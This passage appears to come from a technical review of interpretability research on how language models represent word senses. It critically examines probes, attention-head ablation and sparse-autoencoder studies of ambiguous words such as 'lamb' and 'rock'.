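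Much of this improvement came from comparing relevant with irrelevant text. When the researchers made the same comparison using attention weights alone, disabling the top 50 heads left a score of 0.148, and in one of the six models the heads chosen this way mattered more than those chosen by LOCOS. Using the OV circuit made the method more reliable across models, but the heads it selected were not always more important.

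The method counts only what a head contributes directly to the output, which is a drawback for studying word senses. A head in the first layer might copy information from "marinated" to "lamb", which an MLP then uses to produce the "meat" sense. That head could be essential and still score close to zero. In several of the models, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in late layers, as you would expect if the method missed early heads, although other checks on some of those models gave a similar pattern.

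Gema and colleagues also measured how specific the damage was by subtracting the relative loss on factual recall and arithmetic from the relative loss on retrieval. A score of 1 would mean retrieval was completely lost and the other abilities were untouched. This is a dissociation in one direction only, because they did not look for heads whose removal harms recall or arithmetic but spares retrieval. They also advise treating the top heads as important as a group rather than individually.

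Testing heads in sets is reasonable because their functions overlap so much, but it makes a double dissociation harder to interpret. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 sets of heads, each chosen so that removing it would push a model's narrative into a particular target class. The sets for different targets shared many heads. If the sets for lamb as meat and lamb as an animal also shared many heads, a researcher would have to remove the shared and unshared heads separately. Only the unshared heads could be dedicated to one sense, and removing them might have no effect unless their backups were also removed.

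## Reading senses from layers, sub-layers and heads with probes

Removing a head shows whether the model depends on it, unless backup heads compensate for its loss. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's vectors without changing the model. Researchers have used probes to read word senses from BERT's layers and sub-layers. The studies that come closest to probing single heads either pool all the heads or test grammar instead of senses.

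### What a successful probe shows

Most probes are linear. For two senses, a linear probe computes

$$s=w\cdot x+b$$

where $x$ is the model's vector and training sets $w$ and $b$. For "lamb", it answers "meat" if *s* is positive and "animal" if it is negative. High accuracy means that a flat boundary separates the two groups of vectors. Low accuracy doesn't mean that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

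A probe can also succeed by memorising words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. If "lamb" means meat in 90% of the sentences, a probe that recognises "lamb" and always predicts "meat" will be right 90% of the time. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label. If a probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

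Probes on attention heads could also separate the senses of "lamb" just by detecting which cue word the head has copied. Testing them on cues they weren't trained on, such as "roast" and "woolly", would make this shortcut harder to use.

A model may not use the sense information that a probe can read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the objects' final-layer vectors, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

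Similar gaps occur in language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered hierarchical relations between concepts from four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it found only weakly controlled the predicted words. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could detect ambiguity in a model's vectors, while asking the model directly was unreliable.

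Information that a probe can read may also be a very small part of a vector. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reversed probing by reconstructing a model's vectors from known features. In one speech model, a probe could read phonetic information from the top layers, although that information accounted for a negligible share of the variation in those layers' vectors.

One way to test whether a model uses what a probe finds is to remove the probe's direction from the vectors and measure how the model's performance changes. If the model uses the direction that separates the meat and animal senses of "lamb", removing it should make the model's continuations of a sentence about the meat and a sentence about the animal more alike.

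### Word senses in BERT's vectors

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, ran an early test of word senses in BERT with a simple classifier. They averaged the vectors for each sense of a word in a set of labelled sentences, then gave each new use of the word the sense with the nearest average, or centroid. If a word did not occur in the labelled sentences, they chose its most common sense.

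This method scored 71.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. The gain is small partly because the test uses WordNet's senses, which can be hard even for people to tell apart. Two of WordNet's eight senses for the noun "star" are celestial bodies that differ in whether they are visible at night. Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, cite estimates that people reach about 80% on such fine distinctions and 90% on coarser ones. In their tests with coarser senses, BERT needed only about three example sentences per sense to produce useful centroids.

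Coenen and colleagues also tested whether sense information lies in a small part of the vector. They trained a matrix to map BERT's 768-dimensional vectors to fewer dimensions while keeping different senses apart, and compared it with a random matrix of the same size. The table shows the resulting accuracy for the final layer.

| Dimensions kept | Trained matrix | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26% | 70.74% |
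| 128 | 71.21% | 69.56% |
| 64 | 70.19% | 68.00% |
| 16 | 65.34% | 61.01% |

They concluded that word senses may occupy a lower-dimensional space within the vectors. The random matrix control also loses little accuracy at 128 dimensions, so most of the result doesn't depend on finding a special set of directions for senses.

The figures suggest that a single head could hold a lot of sense information. Each head in this version of BERT works in 64 dimensions, and 64 well-chosen dimensions were enough to keep accuracy above 70%. But the final-layer vectors combine the outputs of all 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so this probe cannot show whether any one head writes that information.

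In another experiment, Coenen and colleagues joined two sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". According to Loureiro and colleagues, the experiment exposed a weakness in BERT, which does not always stay within the boundaries of meaning when it attends to nearby words. A head that picks up cues to a word's sense could therefore pick up one that belongs to a different use of the word.

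### The best layer depends on the model

*How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?* (Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli, 2025) applied the centroid method to every layer of several BERT-style models. It left out words with only one sense and senses with too few examples. The labelled sentences came from SemCor, which uses WordNet's senses, and from a second collection based on the *Oxford Dictionary of English* (ODE). The table gives F1 scores for senses with at least five examples. All four models have 12 layers.

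| Model | SemCor, best layer | SemCor, last layer | ODE, best layer | ODE, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (uncased) | 69.2 (layer 10) | 67.9 | 88.7 (layer 11) | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa | 69.7 (layer 10) | 65.6 | 87.7 (layer 11) | 86.5 |
| ELECTRA | 70.2 (layer 9) | 67.0 | 86.6 (layer 5) | 82.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 71.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 55.2 | 90.5 (layer 7) | 75.9 |

The best layers are near the end in BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in hidden words, and earlier in ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, which are trained to detect words that another network has replaced. Probing only the last layer would have ranked DeBERTa-v3 last on both collections, although its best layer scored higher than any other model's.

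Scores depended much more on the choice of dictionary and sentences than on the model. The same models scored close to 90 on ODE but about 70 on SemCor, so neither score is a general measure of how well they separate senses.

In BERT, the SemCor score rose from 46.7 in layer 1 to 63.0 in layer 4, then more slowly to 69.2 in layer 10. Most of the improvement came early, as it did in the translation encoders that Tang and colleagues probed. Each layer adds the output of its heads and its MLP, so the improvement could come from either.

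Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models from the BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used homonyms with two meanings and had language models write ten sentences for each meaning. Instead of training a probe, they measured the angle between the vectors for each pair of uses and subtracted it from 90 degrees to get a similarity. Their disambiguation score, or D-score, is

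$$D=(S_{\text{same}}-B_{\text{same}})-(S_{\text{cross}}-B_{\text{cross}})$$

Here $S_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between uses with the same meaning, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ is the average between uses with different meanings. The two *B* terms are the similarities between random words from the same sentences. They correct for a model's tendency to make all its vectors similar. For example, if the angles averaged 26 degrees within a meaning and 46 degrees across meanings, the similarities would be 64 and 44. If the two *B* terms were equal, the D-score would be 20.

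| Model | Best layer for English homonyms | D-score |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| BERT-base (uncased) | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |

The best layer varied between models, and most models tested in both languages had a different best layer for each language. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, separated Chinese homonyms best at layer 24. Scores did not rise consistently with model size. GPT-style models are at a disadvantage in this comparison whenever the cue comes after the homonym.

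The best layer also depends on the measure. For the same BERT model, Ma and colleagues found the widest separation at layer 7, while Teglia and colleagues got their best classification at layers 10 and 11. The two studies used different words and sentences, but angles and classifiers can also give different results. Similarly, in Scott and colleagues' experiments, vectors in late layers moved closer together while the predictions kept diverging.

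Some of the separation comes from grammar. Half of Ma and colleagues' homonyms had meanings with different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the action, and the models nearly always separated these more clearly than the other half. In English, part of speech usually made the most difference in layers earlier than the one with the best overall score. A head that only distinguished nouns from verbs could therefore seem to separate senses in a test that used words such as "fly".

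### Attention and MLP sub-layers

Probing the parts of a layer separately comes closer to testing individual heads than probing only the layer's output. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) probed BERT at three points in each of its 12 layers: the combined output of the attention heads, the activations inside the MLP, and the output of the whole layer. This gave 36 linear probes for each set of sentences.

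The first set had short sentences in which the ambiguous word was always the second word, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". The probes read senses from these best in the middle and upper layers. The other sentences came from news and Wikipedia and were longer, with the word in different positions. The probes did very poorly on a small selection of these, and on the full collection their accuracy was about the same everywhere in the model.

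Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that findings about where BERT represents senses do not carry over reliably to other word positions and sentence lengths. But the data sets also differ in ways that make this hard to judge:

| Sentences | Number of sentences | Ambiguous words |
|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed position | 58 | 29 |
| Longer, small selection | 228 | 114 |
| Longer, full collection | 34,879 | 1,432 |

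The researchers used a fifth of each set for testing. For the short sentences, that is only about 12, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by about eight percentage points. Both small sets also have just two sentences per word, one for each sense, so the probe was not trained on any sense in the test sentences unless another word has the same sense label. For example, "newspaper" and "magazine" could share a label such as "company". If the set of short sentences had more shared labels than the set of longer ones, that alone could explain why the probes failed on the longer sentences.

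The full collection has enough sentences, but some senses are much more common than others. A probe that mostly guessed the common senses would get similar accuracy from every part of the model, and Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest this imbalance as one reason for their flat results.

They also compared the vectors for a word's two senses directly. The average cosine similarity was 0.63 for the attention output, 0.73 for the MLP activations and 0.86 for the layer output. The attention output may differ more between senses because it lacks the word's fixed vector, which is the same for both senses. The layer output still includes much of that vector, which makes its two sense vectors more alike. Its similarity to the fixed vector was 0.52, compared with 0.01 for the attention output. The lower similarity between senses in the attention output therefore does not necessarily show that the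 heads carry the senses more clearly than the rest of the layer.

### Clustering Romanian words by attention

In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Using Transformer's Attention Mechanism*, Ion, Păiș and colleagues (2025) used the weights of individual heads to group the senses of 34 Romanian words. They chose polysemous words with two to five senses and excluded homonyms, which they expected to be easier. They report that vectors built from BERT's attention weights gave better sense clusters than BERT's ordinary vectors.

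To build these vectors, they took the three context words with the highest attention weights relative to the ambiguous word from every head in every layer. They then combined the weights for each context word and used a selection of these words as coordinates. In an English example, suppose three heads link "lamb" to "marinated" with weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Averaging these weights, one of the study's options, gives 0.5. With "marinated" and "friendly" as the coordinates, the vector for this sentence would be (0.5, 0). It records that the heads linked "lamb" to "marinated" but not which heads did so.

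The researchers chose their settings using about 1,000 labelled sentences with the adjective "aerian" ("aerial"). They scored the clusters by V-measure:

$$V=\frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

Here *h* is high if each cluster contains only one sense, and *c* is high if each sense stays in one cluster. The score is 100% for a perfect match and 0% if all the sentences are in a single cluster. The table gives the best average for the Romanian sentences and their English translations.

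| Vectors | V-measure for "aerian" |
|---|---|
| BERT's ordinary vectors | 7.4% |
| Attention vectors | 18.8% |
| Both joined together | 9.1% |

The attention vectors scored much higher than the ordinary vectors, but the comparison favoured them. Ion and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the same sentences they used to report their results. They had up to 384 combinations of settings to try for the attention vectors, but only two for the ordinary vectors, one for each clustering method. Trying more settings raises the chance of a high score even when there is no real advantage.

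The clusters did not always follow senses either. When the researchers grouped 5,000 sentences with "aerian", one of the three clusters contained sentences about aerial battles and attacks. The dictionary counts these under the sense relating to air travel, so the cluster reflects a topic rather than a sense. The method makes such groupings more likely because each context word has its own coordinate. "Marinated lamb" and "roast lamb" would have no coordinate in common, so they would be as far apart as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", unless the sentences shared other words.

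For all 34 words, Ion and colleagues then assigned a dictionary sense to each cluster, using up to five example sentences per sense. Average accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 62.1% when they put all of a word's sentences in one cluster. The whole improvement comes from "aerian", the word they had used to choose the settings. Its accuracy rose from 0.3% to 83.9%, because its single cluster had been assigned a sense that occurred only three times. Without "aerian", the averages are 63.3% with clustering and 64.0% with a single cluster.

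Even for "aerian", the method identified only the most common sense and got an F-measure of 0 for all the others. About 87% of the labelled sentences had that sense, so always choosing it would have been more accurate.

The study did not test whether any single head separates the senses. Even if the researchers had built separate vectors for each head and these had separated the senses, that would have been weak evidence for a head dedicated to one sense. A head that gives an attention weight of 0.8 to whichever cue is present would produce (0.8, 0) for "marinated lamb" and (0, 0.8) for "friendly lamb". The two senses would form perfectly separate clusters, although the head treats both the same way.

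It is also unclear how much the attention weights add to a simple list of nearby words. *Embedded in the Labyrinth* (Kaše, Lang and Pavlas, 2025) compared 64 ways of representing the Latin word "labyrinthus", including vectors based on word co-occurrence. Combining different types of vector worked best. The Romanian study has no comparison with co-occurrence vectors, so its results may depend more on which words appear near the ambiguous one than on what the heads do with them.

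### Probes on individual heads

*Decoding Probing* (2024) probed heads separately for grammar, training probes on the attention patterns of 20 heads in GPT-2 XL and testing them on 12 linguistic phenomena. Most individual heads had F1 scores below 0.8. A few did consistently well, while many were better at some phenomena than others. The study suggests that individual heads capture parts of the grammar and that only all the heads together capture the whole.

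Coenen and colleagues had earlier trained a linear probe on the attention weights between pairs of words, keeping the weights from each of BERT's 144 heads separate. The probe was 85.8% accurate at detecting whether two words were grammatically related and 71.9% accurate at identifying which of 30 relations they had. Because such a probe has a separate coefficient for every head, the same design could show which heads best predict a word's sense. The coefficients would need careful interpretation, since the way a probe divides them between two similar heads can be almost arbitrary.

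Both methods use attention patterns, so they miss what the heads write. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to study a head's QK and OV circuits without training a probe for each task. It splits each circuit's matrix into singular vectors, which are directions ranked by how strongly the matrix responds to them. Information passes between two words only if their vectors match suitable directions in both matrices. Each direction can then be interpreted separately, which is useful for heads with several functions.

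Cho and colleagues found that context affects words selectively. In Llama 3.2-1B, for example, nouns for people such as "student" changed the vector at "who" more than the vector at "which". The study did not test word senses, but its method could show whether cues for a word's meat sense and cues for its animal sense use different directions in the same head or directions in different heads.

A direct sense probe would use the output of each head at the ambiguous word. BERT would need 144 probes, each with 64 inputs if the output is taken before the output matrix. The test words should have at least three senses, because a head that detects only one sense can still separate two. The test sentences should use cue words that were not in the training sentences, and each head's probe should be compared with a probe on all the heads in its layer. With 144 heads, the best one may look good by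 chance, so the researcher should choose it on one set of words and report its accuracy on another.

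## Word form against word meaning in neurons, attention outputs and sparse features

A neuron that is active for "lamb" the meat and "lamb" the animal may combine two meanings, or it may just detect the word "lamb". Probes for word senses don't distinguish these cases, but two teams have tried to. Minegishi and colleagues tested whether the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) change when a word's sense changes. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between neuron activations comes from a shared word and how much from a shared meaning. Both teams also examined attention outputs, where their results seem to conflict.

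### Testing the most active feature

Minegishi and colleagues built a test called PS-Eval with 1,112 sentence pairs from an existing collection. The two sentences in each pair share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, such as a "space" in the jungle and a "space" between someone's teeth. In the other half, the meaning differs.

Minegishi and colleagues add a phrase such as "The space means" after each sentence and read the model's activation at this second "space". A GPT-style model can then use the whole original sentence, including any cue that came after the first "space". They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn the activation into features, then check whether the most active feature is the same for both sentences.

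Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that get different top features. Accuracy is the average of the two because there are equal numbers of both kinds of pair. Chance accuracy is 0.5. The table gives results for publicly available SAEs.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
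| Pythia-70M | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

In GPT-2 Small, the top feature was the same for 94% of the same-meaning pairs and 62% of the different-meaning pairs. The top feature therefore depends partly on the word's sense, but usually stays the same when the sense changes. In the other two models, the two rates differed by only about four percentage points. Gemma 2 2B is by far the largest of the three models, but the SAEs also differ in their training and in the layer they cover, so the table is poor evidence about the effect of model size.

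Minegishi and colleagues also looked at which next tokens some of the top features in GPT-2 Small promote. For "space" meaning outer space, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for "space" meaning a gap, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". These two features seem to follow the meaning. But for "ball" meaning a dance, the top two were "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics", so that feature seems to respond to the letters rather than the meaning.

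### Whether attention separates senses better

In SAEs trained on different layers of GPT-2 Small, specificity rose from about layer 6 of 12 onward. Minegishi and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of layer 4. The attention SAE had by far the highest specificity. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues summarize this result as "Polysemy is Captured in Attention" in a summary slide, *Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*.

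However, the attention SAE also had the lowest F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, which here is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning. We would expect high specificity and low F1 if the top feature in attention outputs changed more often, whatever the reason. The following invented example starts with one SAE and breaks a quarter of its matches at random.

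| | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meaning | Specificity | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| After | 67.5% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Specificity rises even as the SAE gets worse at telling senses apart. Minegishi and colleagues calculate that an SAE with random features would have a specificity of almost 1, an F1 of almost 0 and an accuracy of 0.5. They advise against interpreting specificity alone. Accuracy, which counts both kinds of pair equally, would be a fairer basis for the claim about attention.

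A plausible reason the top feature changes more often in attention outputs is that the heads at the second "space" copy information from the original sentence, and the wording of that sentence differs even when the meaning of "space" does not. A head that copied "jungle" in one case and "teeth" in the other would change its output, although "space" means a gap in both sentences.

The rise in specificity with depth has the same weakness. Between layers 4 and 6, recall fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with the standard SAE, and accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.637 at the default dictionary size. The features at layer 6 changed more often but were no better overall at tracking the sense. The comparison of attention with the other components covers only layer 4. Each attention SAE covers all the heads in its layer together.

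### Four kinds of sentence pair

PS-Eval always compares two uses of the same word, so it cannot measure how much two different words with one meaning have in common. Ait Hou and Hwa added that comparison. Their design has four kinds of pair, shown here for "rock":

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "rock" (stone) and "rock" (stone) | "rock" (stone) and "rock" (music) |
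| Different word | "rock" (stone) and "stone" | "rock" (stone) and "meeting" |

They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a corpus in which people have labeled word senses. For each word, they chose two clearly distinct senses with the same part of speech, so grammar cannot explain the differences as it could for "fly", which can be a noun or a verb. They found suitable synonyms for 251 of the words. They recorded the MLP neuron activations at the target word and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of activations.

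They summarise the result as the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{S_{\text{same word, different meaning}}-S_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{S_{\text{same word, same meaning}}-S_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

Each *S* is an average similarity. Suppose the similarities are 0.50 for the same word and meaning, 0.40 for the same word with a different meaning, 0.30 for synonyms and 0.20 for unrelated words. The ratio is then

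$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{0.40-0.30}{0.50-0.20}\approx0.33$$

The ratio is easier to interpret if sharing a word always adds a fixed amount *f* to the similarity, and sharing a meaning always adds *m*. In the example, *f* is 0.20 and *m* is 0.10. Substituting them into the formula gives

$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{f-m}{f+m}$$

The ratio is 0 when word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 when meaning contributes nothing. The word's share of the combined contribution is $(1+R_{\text{lex}})/2$, so the ratio of 0.33 in the example corresponds to a share of two thirds, not one third.

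This interpretation fails if the effect of sharing a meaning depends on whether the word is also the same. Ait Hou and Hwa report that this interaction was below 0.04 in every model and call it small. That limit is well below some of the gaps they measured in GPT-2 Small, which were around 0.12, but it is close to the gap of 0.041 in LLaMA-2-70B, where the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

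### Results from 110 million to 70 billion parameters

In all nine models, the same word used in two senses produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning. The table gives the ratio for six of the models.

| Model | Parameters | First layer | Lowest value in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 110 million | 0.69 | 0.25 |
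| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 0.91 | 0.25 |

LLaMA-2-70B had an average ratio of 0.45 over its 80 layers. The ratio stayed above zero at every layer of every model. Its lowest value shows no clear trend with model size, since GPT-2 Small and Pythia-12B both reach 0.29. If word and meaning contribute additively to the overlap, the word accounts for more than 60% of it even in the layers where meaning matters most.

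Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect does not come only from the fixed vectors, because in GPT-style models the ratio is higher in the first layer than in those vectors. In GPT-2 Small, it is 0.735 in the first layer and 0.713 in the fixed vectors. But by the second layer it has fallen below both, to 0.629. A simpler description is that both senses start from the same vector and context gradually makes their representations differ, while the shared word remains important throughout.

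Some of the overlap may also arise because the model has not yet read the words that show which sense is meant. Ait Hou and Hwa measure activations at the ambiguous word itself in ordinary sentences, where those words often come later. Of the nine models, only BERT and ELECTRA can use later words, which may be one reason BERT has the lowest ratio. PS-Eval avoids this problem by repeating the ambiguous word after the sentence.

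As with R², cosines may understate how well a model separates senses. Scott and colleagues cite evidence that a few dimensions with extreme values can dominate cosine similarity. They also describe a 2024 study by Capone and colleagues in which models rated the similarity of different uses of polysemous words. The ratings moderately matched human judgements but only weakly matched the similarity of the models' own vectors. A model with a high ratio in a late layer could therefore still treat the two senses quite differently. But Ait Hou and Hwa found the same ordering when they compared which neurons were active, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole result.

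### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

To examine neurons individually, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a selectivity index for each neuron and word:

$$\text{SSI}=\frac{|\mu_A-\mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the neuron's average activations for the two senses, and σ is the typical spread of its activations within a sense. If a neuron averages 3 for "rock" as stone and 1 for "rock" as music, with a spread of 0.8, its index is 2.5. A neuron counts as sense-selective if its index is above 2, and as sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and it is more active than the median.

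In the models with 12 layers, between 0.49% and 0.88% of the neurons in a layer were sense-selective. For GPT-2 Small, that is roughly 22 to 27 of the 3,072 neurons per layer. Some probably passed by chance, because the words had only 5 to 15 sentences per sense. If activations are normally distributed and unrelated to the sense, about 1.3% of neurons would score above 2 with five sentences per sense, but only about 0.03% would with ten, which is close to the average.

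Ait Hou and Hwa identified neurons that respond reliably to one word, without using sense labels. In GPT-2 Small, 67.3% of these neurons were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. This is good evidence that many neurons active for both senses of a word detect the word itself, and that counting them as superposition is a mistake.

Strongly selective neurons are rare, but other neurons also carry information about senses. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers on GPT-2 Small's neuron activations to identify the senses of 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences. Accuracy was 89.8% with the most selective quarter of the neurons, 88.3% with all of them, and 83.6% with only the sense-blind ones. A classifier can therefore identify the sense from many neurons that each respond to it only weakly, which is consistent with the distributed reading.

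In a test on the SemCor words, the difference was larger. Classifiers were 91.1% accurate using selective neurons, 68.9% using random ones and 41.9% using sense-blind ones. But the researchers appear to have selected the neurons using the same sentences they tested the classifiers on, which would exaggerate the difference. The 41.9% is a sign of this kind of problem, because guessing between two equally common senses would give 50%.

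### Removing the neurons for one sense

Ait Hou and Hwa then removed groups of neurons and measured the effect on each sense separately, which none of the experiments on attention heads had done. For 53 words in GPT-2 Small, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons across all the layers with those neurons' average activations, but only at the ambiguous word.

The table shows the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Positive numbers mean worse predictions. "Specificity" here is the difference between the effects on the two senses, not the PS-Eval measure.

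| | Neurons for sense A removed | Neurons for sense B removed | Sense-blind neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Sentences with sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

This comes close to the double dissociation that a test for sense-dedicated heads would need. Removing the neurons for sense A mainly harms sense A, and removing those for sense B mainly harms sense B. The result for B is much stronger. Removing the neurons selected for sense A changed perplexity on that sense by 0.55, but removing random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the opposite direction, so the result for A is hard to distinguish from noise.

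Ait Hou and Hwa describe removing selective neurons as 6.6 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones, but that figure averages the two selective groups. For sense A alone, the specificity is less than three times that of the sense-blind group and about twice that of the random group.

The ratios also don't show how small some of the effects are. For the word "match", removing selective neurons in one layer was 5.5 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones, but the sense-blind figure was only 0.010, so the selective one was about 0.055. The model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of between about 0.0001 and 0.001, compared with 1.76 for the invented "loan" and "mud" predictions used earlier to explain this measure.

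In a more direct test, Ait Hou and Hwa checked whether GPT-2 Small gave higher probability to words that fit the intended sense, such as "loan" or "river" for "bank". It did so 73% of the time. Removing selective neurons lowered that rate by 8 percentage points, while removing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1.

In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing sense-blind or random neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. This smaller difference might mean that larger models spread senses over more neurons, but it could also arise because a group of about 50 neurons is a much smaller part of a layer with 20,000 neurons than of one with 3,000.

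Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME, which changes a model's predictions by editing its MLP weights, to alter the prediction for one sense of a word. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised its selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. This gain was statistically reliable but modest in practice, since most of the damage to the other sense would remain.

### Sparse features that blend senses

If superposition were the only reason neurons respond to both senses, an SAE with enough features should separate the senses. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. For each word, they counted the features that fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They called a feature sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its selectivity index was below 0.5. The table gives the sense-blind share for two dictionary sizes, with layers numbered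 from 0.

| Layer | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In Pythia-410M, between 19% and 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word were sense-blind. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the smaller SAE had about 19 active features per word, and about 3 of them were sense-blind.

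Ait Hou and Hwa interpret sense-blind features as detectors of word form, but their main example does not fit this interpretation. One feature at layer 8 was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature this common cannot identify any particular word. It might respond to a word's position in the sentence, or to something else unrelated to the word's form or meaning. The 18% to 36% range is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of active features that could be word detectors.

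These results are compatible with those from PS-Eval, although they look different. In PS-Eval, the most active feature in GPT-2 Small was the same for 62% of different-meaning pairs, while fewer than a third of all active features were sense-blind. The strongest feature, which is the only one PS-Eval measures, may often represent the word itself, while many weaker features vary with the context.

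The two studies also seem to disagree about whether a larger dictionary helps. Minegishi and colleagues found that accuracy at layer 4 rose from 0.60 to 0.67 as the number of SAE features increased from 8 to 64 times the number of activation dimensions, then levelled off. Ait Hou and Hwa compared two SAEs with about 43 and 171 times as many features as GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, so most of the improvement had probably already happened at the smaller size.

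*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* did find less overlap in larger SAEs, but it compared parts of speech, which are broader categories than word senses. In Gemma 2 2B, all four parts of speech it tested shared about 38% of the most active neurons. The shared portion was about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features and lower still in one with 65,000. Nouns and verbs are usually different words, so an SAE can separate them partly by word form, but word form doesn't help it separate two senses of "rock".

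Other recent work suggests that SAEs favour surface details for reasons unrelated to ambiguous words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, point out that training an SAE to reconstruct individual tokens rewards it for representing wording and formatting as well as meaning. They examined 1,000 random features of a standard SAE for Qwen3.5-9B and found that 17.2% represented a high-level concept. They counted a feature as high-level if it responded to the same idea in at least six of ten texts and no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain the response. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that 30% to 78% of top-ranked features depended heavily on particular tokens.

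Changing the training can reduce this tendency. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before training, which raised the share of high-level features to 34.8%. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that uses token order and produces one set of features that tracks meaning and context and another that tracks syntax. But such features may be better at identifying a text's topic than a word's sense. The average over a cookery passage would probably be much the same whether "lamb" in it meant the meat or the animal.

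### Attention outputs with all the heads joined together

In an appendix, Ait Hou and Hwa applied the same four comparisons to attention outputs at the ambiguous word. Outputs were again more similar for two senses of one word than for two words with the same meaning, at every layer of every model. In early layers, the ratio was comparable to that for MLP neurons.

Attention outputs can encode a word's form without resembling its fixed vector. When a head at "rock" attends to that same token, its OV circuit changes the direction of the word's vector, but in the same way each time. This is one way to reconcile the result with the earlier finding that BERT's attention outputs had almost no similarity to the fixed vectors.

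Both studies find that word sense matters more in later layers of GPT-2 Small, but the change appears at different depths. Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio falls fastest in the first five layers, while specificity on PS-Eval starts to rise at about layer 6. The repeated word in PS-Eval may explain the delay, because some heads may copy the sense from the first "space" only after earlier layers have computed it there.

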